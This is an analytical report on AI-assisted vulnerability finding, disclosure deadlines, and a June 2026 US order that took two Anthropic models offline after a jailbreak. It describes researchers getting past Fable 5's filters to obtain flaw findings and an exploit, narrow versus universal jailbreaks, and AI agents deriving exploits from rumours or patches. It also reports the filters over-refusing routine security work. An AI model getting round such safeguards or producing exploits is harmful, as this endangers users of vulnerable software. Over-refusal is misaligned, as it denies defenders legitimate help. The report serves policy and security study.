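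Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck argues for something close to that. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repaired flaws, calls the result a staggering failure, and notes that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen compared these numbers with Anthropic's and explained why they differ. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas Anthropic's 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The 629 figure is the better one for judging the size of the backlog. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen also notes, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

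Garrity also cites a jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, but he misunderstands the label. He reads the jump as confirmation of his earlier warning that the longer findings wait, the likelier it is that somebody else finds and fixes them. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the jump is not evidence of rediscovery by others. An earlier VulnCheck post offers better evidence for Garrity's warning. It describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, and lists several patches that came out before Anthropic's report did.

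The complaint about quality is better supported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May. After hours of checking, one low-severity flaw remained. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Curl is small and heavily examined, so it may be an unusually poor place to look for new flaws. Still, some of the 4,458 reports open in November must be duplicates, false alarms or trivial bugs, and a withdrawal would do no harm by delaying those.

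### Why Firefox was faster

Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla made these repairs while the maintainers of 281 open-source projects were producing their first 97 patches. The 271 includes only flaws that were fixed, so it doesn't give a repair rate, but it does show how many flaws one well-staffed team can fix.

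Mozilla could run the model on its own code and have its own engineers fix the flaws, so findings didn't have to go through an outside firm and wait for a write-up before reaching a volunteer with a day job. Mozilla could also assign more than 100 people to the patches and decide when to release them. Other companies that repair their own code have been quick too. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers owning the code.

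Withdrawing a model interrupts the most work at a team like Mozilla's, which uses the model at many steps and completes the repairs it starts. But such a team can also switch models easily, as Mozilla's engineers reported. A volunteer with forty unread reports loses little when the search for more flaws stops. Withdrawal probably hurts teams in between the most, because they depend on one model to write and test patches and haven't built a system that would work with another, though nobody has published a count of these teams.

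### Disclosure deadlines

Coordinated disclosure sets a deadline so that the software's maker can't leave a report unaddressed indefinitely. When Glasswing began, the common limit was 90 days, twice the 45 days that CERT/CC set in 2000. Since 2021, Google's security research team, Project Zero, had allowed 90 days for a patch and another 30 for users to install it. Anthropic also allowed 90 days, and generally waited about 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details.

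Both changed their rules within a few days of each other in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days and publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, patched or not. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Under the old rule, a maker who released a patch on day 85 gave users 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. Now users get five days if the patch comes on day 85 and 80 if it comes on day 10, so the new rule rewards faster patching.

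Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure limit to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who receive a critical report on 31 December will have until 31 March, while those who receive one a day later will have until 31 January. Maintainers making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic will work out separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. The new rules do not cover unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

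The two organisations give similar reasons. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time made sense when someone else was unlikely to find it within a few months. Anthropic now sees more rediscovery as models improve, and Silvanovich considers a flaw reported today a much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Neither gives a rate that could replace the old estimates of rediscovery, but both see many flaws, and both chose rules that put more pressure on the people they report to.

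Anthropic allows more time for lesser flaws, while Silvanovich gives every flaw the same limit. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not whether attackers will find it. That is right about the attackers, but a deadline also determines what maintainers work on next. The makers Silvanovich consulted worried that a very short limit could push them to repair Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones reported by other people. It might also lead some makers to conclude that they can't meet the deadline and stop trying.

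Project Zero therefore spread the change over more than a year. Silvanovich writes that an immediate cut could have harmed users by exposing unrepaired flaws while makers were still improving their processes. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice and did not change the deadlines for existing reports.

Deadlines can only speed up maintainers who have time to spare. A large company that has put off a repair can assign engineers to it, but a volunteer usually can't. Anthropic's 90-day limit evidently didn't get most of the May flaws patched, and Anthropic didn't strictly enforce it. In November it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the limit without being published, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days.

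### When the tool stops and the deadline doesn't

Deadlines run from the date of the report, and neither policy stops them automatically when a model goes offline. A flaw that Anthropic reported on the day Glasswing began was due for publication 90 days later, on 6 July. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline on day 66 and came back on day 84. A maintainer who had planned to finish the patch with Fable 5 in the second half of June would have had six days left when it came back.

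In June the limits were long enough to absorb most such delays. Eighteen days is a fifth of the old 90-day limit, but three-fifths of the new 30-day limit and more than twice the seven days allowed for a flaw under attack. Suppose a withdrawal starts on the day a team receives a report of a critical flaw that needs 14 days of work, the average that Anthropic reported in May. If all work stops for 18 days, the patch is ready on day 32, well within the old limit but two days past the new one. If the team continues at half speed, it does nine days' worth of work before the model returns and finishes on day 23. So even under the new limit, a single repair like this would miss the deadline only if the team could do almost nothing without the model.

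A slowdown does more harm when reports wait in a queue. A team that normally patches each flaw on day 25, after the report has waited 11 days for its turn, has five days to spare. If it works at half speed for 18 days, it falls nine days behind. It will then miss the deadline for every report in the queue until it catches up, unless it asks for and gets extensions on all of them at once.

Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines for events beyond its reasonable control, and a government order to switch off its model would presumably qualify. Project Zero would find it harder to move its deadlines, because Silvanovich has removed most special cases so that software can apply the policy automatically. The team still makes rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors.

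Extending a deadline prevents only the harm that publication would do. Keeping a flaw secret for 18 more days also gives attackers more time to find it themselves and increases the chance that word of it will leak.

### When a rumour is enough

A leak used to matter mainly if it contained details. Someone who heard only that an image-processing library mishandled picture sizes still had to read the code, guess at the mistake and build a file to test the guess. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, does all of that by itself. The rumour lets it skip most of the library and read the few parts of the code that handle width and height.

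In 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, got his own AI agents to find an exploit when he knew only roughly what the security problem was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account, which says he could have been using the exploit well before the public patch came out. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret.

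This is one person's experience, and an experienced maintainer probably gets more out of a vague hint than most criminals would. But Project Zero's judgement of what happens after a patch supports the same conclusion. A patch is a much better hint than a rumour, because it shows which lines were wrong. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch so quickly that zero days is a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time they need, far below Ablon and Bogart's old median of 22 days. Project Zero therefore stopped withholding details for 30 days after a patch. By then the delay did little to protect users, and it might have made them feel safer than they were.

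Secrecy is hardest to keep when many organisations need the same fix. They then agree on an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret until a set date when they all release their patches. Moussouris traces such multiparty disclosures to a bug that Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The invented photo library would be another case, since a few hundred programs include it. Telling all their developers early gives them time to prepare, but any of them could leak the flaw.

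Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation in an embargo has a 1% chance of leaking information. The chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200. When only a full description of a flaw was dangerous, the chance for each organisation might have been far below 1%. If a careless remark in a chat channel is now enough for an attacker, the chance is higher, and a large embargo offers little more secrecy than a public announcement.

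The obvious response is to make embargoes smaller and shorter, and some projects have begun to do without embargoes altogether. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. Others are trying to manage embargoes better. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, around 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. One team handling many embargoes should leak less than hundreds of separate maintainers, but it would also be a very attractive target.

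Interrupting a repair is riskier when rumours spread fast. If a team loses its model halfway through a patch under embargo, other people already know that something is wrong and perhaps roughly where. Each day of delay gives them another chance to mention it, and an attacker who hears needs only an agent that still works. Madhavapeddy used his own agents in his test. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy had no access to Glasswing's models and was asking for it so that OCaml's maintainers could keep up.

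## The June 2026 order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 12 June 2026 gave Anthropic's customers no notice, and within five hours all users of the two models had lost access. If sudden withdrawals hurt defenders more than attackers, some sign of it should have appeared in the next 18 days. During that time, people argued a great deal about whether the government had been right to act, but said much less about what defenders had been doing with the models when they lost access.

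### From release to return

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute this partly to the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. By the time Fable 5 was ready, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

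Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer filters. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

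Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

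Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter followed late that afternoon, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

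On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's version of events. On Sunday the security leaders published their open letter, and Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington for talks. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. A customer sued the government on 23 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government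 standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

In his first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He said the requirement applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republishes Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter.

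The rule also applied inside the United States, through a legal concept called a deemed export. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law may treat that as exporting it to the person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign national excludes citizens and lawful residents but includes nearly everyone else, such as a software engineer on a temporary work visa.

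Suppose a bank in Ohio has built Fable 5 into a tool that reviews its code. Every request reaches Anthropic from the bank's account, whether it comes from an American, a contractor in Poland or an automated system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which staff, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, even indirectly, and to check whether a tool might switch to a restricted model automatically. That would take a large company days or weeks. Anthropic had one evening, so it could comply safely only by cutting off everyone's access.

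It's less clear that the government regretted this result. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the real goal was to block everyone, including Americans, and that export law was just the tool. The order of events supports him. Both sides say officials first asked Anthropic to take the model down completely and turned to export controls when it didn't. The letter of 26 June also shows that a narrower rule was possible. If Lutnick had issued its list of approved organisations on 12 June, they could have kept working with Mythos 5.

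Export law was poorly suited to the order. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds against every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

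The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of the model, giving access is rather like handing over the technology. The essay in Harvard Law Review calls this argument unconvincing, because the same rules don't treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The customer that sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, also argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

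The Commerce Department can issue an "is informed" letter quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, don't have to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). So nobody was formally required to ask the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, what its security teams would lose.

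### The case for the order

Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. It then released one, Fable 5, to the public and relied on filters to block the dangerous abilities. Within three days, one of its investors had found a way past the filters. An official who knew this might reasonably act before finding out how far the failure went.

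Sacks made roughly this case. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government reported the bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as saying "Dario refused". Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for wanting Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, then dismissing a way round its safeguards as not serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks denied any link with Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government, including a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

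The "withdraw it" half of "fix it or withdraw it" is well supported. The official who spoke to Axios also said that Anthropic had resisted withdrawing the model, and Anthropic has never claimed to agree with withdrawing it. The "fix it" half is doubtful. Anthropic did eventually train a new filter against the technique, but it worked on the problem with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and couldn't have done that in 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, so the company knew somewhat more than the lack of details from the government might suggest. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated.

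Critics said the order unfairly singled out one company when other models could do the same things. An administration official answered that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set and so weren't national security threats in the same way. The official said models at that level needed to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own systems. The two sides were partly talking about different things. The critics compared what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests with what other models could do, while the government seems to have worried more about what the next bypass might unlock, which can't be judged well from that comparison. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in early testing, according to InfoQ's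 *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report that Tom's Hardware summarises. An Anthropic spokesperson said that nobody had mentioned this during the talks about the bypass and that the company blocks access from China. If the suspicion was well founded, it was a better reason to restrict Mythos than anything in Amazon's findings, but a weak reason to remove Fable 5 from American companies.

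Another argument for the order is that a government with doubts about a model does less damage by acting in the first week than by acting later, when people have built their work around it. Waiting until September would have interrupted many more repairs. But officials knew about the release in advance and could have asked for a delay.

The main weakness in the government's case is the lack of published evidence. Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account of their opinion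 is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the filters whose weakness had prompted the order.

### The case against it

Anthropic's defence depends on the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour while a universal one unlocks a whole range. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration of the reported technique were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

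Anthropic had never claimed that its filters would stop everything. It used several layers of protection so that narrow jailbreaks would yield little and universal ones would be hard to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could monitor for misuse, which lost it some goodwill. Microsoft, for example, removed Fable 5 from an internal tool because the retention rule conflicted with its own policy, InfoQ reports.

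Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, AI companies could hardly release new models at all. This is a good objection to a general rule, because security experts know of no model that resists every jailbreak, but it's weaker against a rule that covers only models with Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so under a law, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

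In their letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, the security leaders asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing such risks. Axios counted more than 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday 14 June. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reported 54 the next day, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported close to 150 by 16 June.

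The signatories argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any good coding assistant, and that the order took the best models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug.

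AI Village, a group of AI security researchers that helped draft the letter, put more weight on open-source developers. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) argues that many of these developers use AI to keep up as attackers take less time to exploit reported flaws, and that many aren't US citizens. An order limited to foreigners would therefore have hindered repairs to American software even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving its American customers.

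The signatories called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. If that is right, both defenders and attackers could have switched to other models, which would weaken the letter's case against blocking access. That case is strongest if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at what Amazon had reported but was better at the rest of a repair, such as understanding a large program and writing a patch that doesn't break it. That is plausible, since Anthropic sold the model mainly for long coding tasks. But the signatories also recalled that Fable 5 refused so much security work that its filters became a joke among security people on the day it came out.

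Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote on Luta Security's site that the flaws in Amazon's research paper were either already public or planted by the researchers for the test. Neither kind gives an attacker a new way into a real system, although a model that finds planted flaws can presumably find others. She also argued that US export controls cannot reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 within months. Her view carries some weight because she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and spent years helping to renegotiate an earlier set of export controls that had accidentally covered defensive work.

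Her prediction that any fix would make the model worse for defenders was roughly right. The new filter blocks the reported technique almost every time, but Anthropic says it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Who lost which model

| Who | What they lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| The public and most businesses | Fable 5, three days after its release | Opus 4.8 and other older Claude models |
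| Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, also after three days | Older Claude models and, for some, Mythos Preview |
| Parts of the NSA, including its red teams | Access to Mythos | Possibly earlier versions, under older agreements |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A promised place in Glasswing | Models open to the public |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both new models, with Mythos 5 allowed again from 26 June and Fable 5 from 30 June | Older Claude models |

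Most customers lost a model that they had barely started to use, but some of Glasswing's members had been working with an older model, Mythos Preview, since April. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco said they still had it. However, only some early users kept access, and Anthropic didn't explain how it chose them. Losing Mythos Preview after two months of work was probably worse for an organisation than losing Fable 5.

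The NSA's red teams may have been in that position. A red team is a group of authorised testers who try to break into their own organisation's systems so that it can fix the weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts that an American official told a journalist at The Economist that the NSA's teams had lost Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing. The model had evidently been useful to them. Senator Mark Warner had said that it broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, though the official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the remark referred to a red-team exercise. These teams come closest to being a named defender whose work the order interrupted. They lost help with finding weaknesses, but nobody has said whether any repairs stopped as a result.

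Allied governments also lost access or the prospect of it. At the start of June, Anthropic had told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, but after the order it told the agency that it no longer could. The British government asked for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Swire thought the loss of access would also hurt the United States, because American banks depend on the security of the foreign banks they deal with.

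The 18-day figure applies to Fable 5. Organisations on Lutnick's list could get Mythos 5 back after two weeks, plus the time Anthropic needed to reconnect them. Other Glasswing partners may have waited longer than 18 days, because on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

### What harm anyone measured

Many people predicted that the order would do harm. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching, split teams with foreign members and push people towards less visible workarounds. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security, told Poireault that such an abrupt cut would cause huge logistical problems.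 Both spoke within days of the order, when they could only guess at its effects.

None of the critics quoted in June by Axios, Bloomberg Government, Scientific American and Infosecurity Magazine named a patch that the order delayed. Scientific American offered Mozilla and Cloudflare as examples of what defenders stood to lose, but both had done the work it described before the order, using older models. The order may still have interrupted repairs without anyone reporting it, because a company has little reason to announce that it is behind on fixing a known hole in its product.

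The dates suggest that the shutdown did little harm to work begun with the two new models. A team that started a typical two-week patch with Fable 5 on the morning of its release would have been about a fifth of the way through when the model went offline. It could then have continued with Opus 4.8, perhaps more slowly. Teams that had moved longer projects from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 had more to lose, unless they could move back.

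Anthropic's public counts cover flaws in open-source software before and after the shutdown, but there is no count for the day the models went offline or the day they came back. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its list of findings unchanged from 22 May until about the start of September.

The available figures allow a rough comparison of patching rates. Anthropic knew of 97 patches on 22 May, 421 around the start of September and 629 on 2 November. If the middle count is dated 1 September, maintainers released 324 patches in the first 102 days, which include the shutdown, and 208 in the next 62, or about 3.2 a day and then 3.4. At the later rate, the first period would have produced about 342 patches, 18 more than it did. If maintainers had worked at half that rate throughout the shutdown, the shortfall would have been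 about 30.

The patch counts are compatible with no harm at all and with a fairly serious interruption, because the apparent small slowdown depends heavily on when Anthropic took the September count. If it took the count on 28 August, the first period had 15 more patches than the later pace would have produced. If it took the count on 5 September, the first period had 56 fewer. Maintainers also had more reports to work on by the autumn, so the pace might have risen anyway.

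A better test would check whether losing the models delayed open-source repairs. On 9 June, three days before the order, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 168 findings that would reach the 90-day disclosure limit within the next 30 days, a period that includes the whole shutdown. Open-source projects record the date of every change to their code, so once Anthropic has published the details of these flaws, a researcher could look up when each patch appeared and compare the 18 days of the shutdown with the weeks on either side. The result still wouldn't cover private repairs by Glasswing's partners.

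People have argued that the order harmed defenders, but nobody has measured that harm yet. The order's benefit is no better documented. Neither Sacks's post nor Kessler's testimony, as reported, includes an example of an attack that the order prevented. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result, so the attackers the order was meant to stop may not yet have been using the model.

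## What attackers and defenders could use instead

If attackers weren't yet using Fable 5 when it went offline, the order can only have hurt them by denying them a tool they would have picked up later. How much that hurt them depends on what else they could use. According to Axios, the security leaders wrote in their open letter that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the White House. Defenders could use all of those models too, so the better the substitutes were, the less the order hurt either side.

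### What the other models could do

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the ones Fable 5 had identified. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic tested those three models and five others (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4) on that flaw. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which is from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

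The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the government and Amazon were reviewing the same evidence and could have contradicted it. The result is good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about how the underlying model compares with others, because every model passed the test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other. An official worried about the next bypass needed to know how much worse the substitutes were on hard problems.

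*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compares a new Chinese open-weight model with three American ones. In ExploitBench, the hardest security test, a model gets a flawed copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 such flaws, and each exploit earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from reproducing the crash to running the attacker's own code. The other tests in the table are a set of hacking puzzles and a programming test, in which the model rewrites a tool in another language and has to pass hidden checks.

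| Model | Building exploits (%) | Hacking puzzles (%) | Rewriting programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |

The models that could all repeat Amazon's demonstration differed widely in how well they handled harder exploits. Mythos 5 did better still. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a 36.7% success rate for Mythos 5 on a set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

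In the spring, GPT-5.5 had looked like a closer match for Mythos Preview. It scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score. When AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, that version took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

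For most attackers, though, the relevant model was Fable 5 with its filters on. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the shutdown. An attacker who couldn't get past the filters lost very little in June, because Opus 4.8 had already been handling the dangerous requests. The order could have greatly hindered only attackers who had a better bypass than Amazon's, would soon have found one, or had got hold of Mythos itself.

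### Finding a flaw and using it

In a race for the backlog, finding flaws matters more than building exploits, because an attacker first has to find a flaw that defenders already know about. The substitutes seem to have been much closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The best models already had nearly perfect scores on every comparable test of finding flaws. Epoch AI did find a sharp rise in published flaws at 21 large organisations, with serious ones 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many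 of the same flaws with the same spending.

The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos. AISLE's test is a bit like Anthropic's own comparison, since recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it in a large program. Semgrep, another security company, tested models on one common type of website flaw, which lets a user open another person's records by changing a reference number. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* puts GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos on such tasks. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% in Semgrep's test, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, so it was far from reliable. The headline is also too broad for a result about one type of flaw.

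Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This helps a defender, who has to deal with every report, more than an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works. Anthropic's own researchers, however, were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

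### How far behind the open models were

Attackers could use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 only through companies that filter requests and close accounts. Nobody can impose those controls on an open-weight model running on a private server, so open-weight models are the best guide to what a determined attacker would have had anyway. Kimi K2.7 was already out when the order came, and GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for security work at its release, which suggests that Kimi K2.7 was no better.

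AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model with about the same score. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The government could have known the approximate lag before it acted, because Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said on 4 June that open models might be only five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

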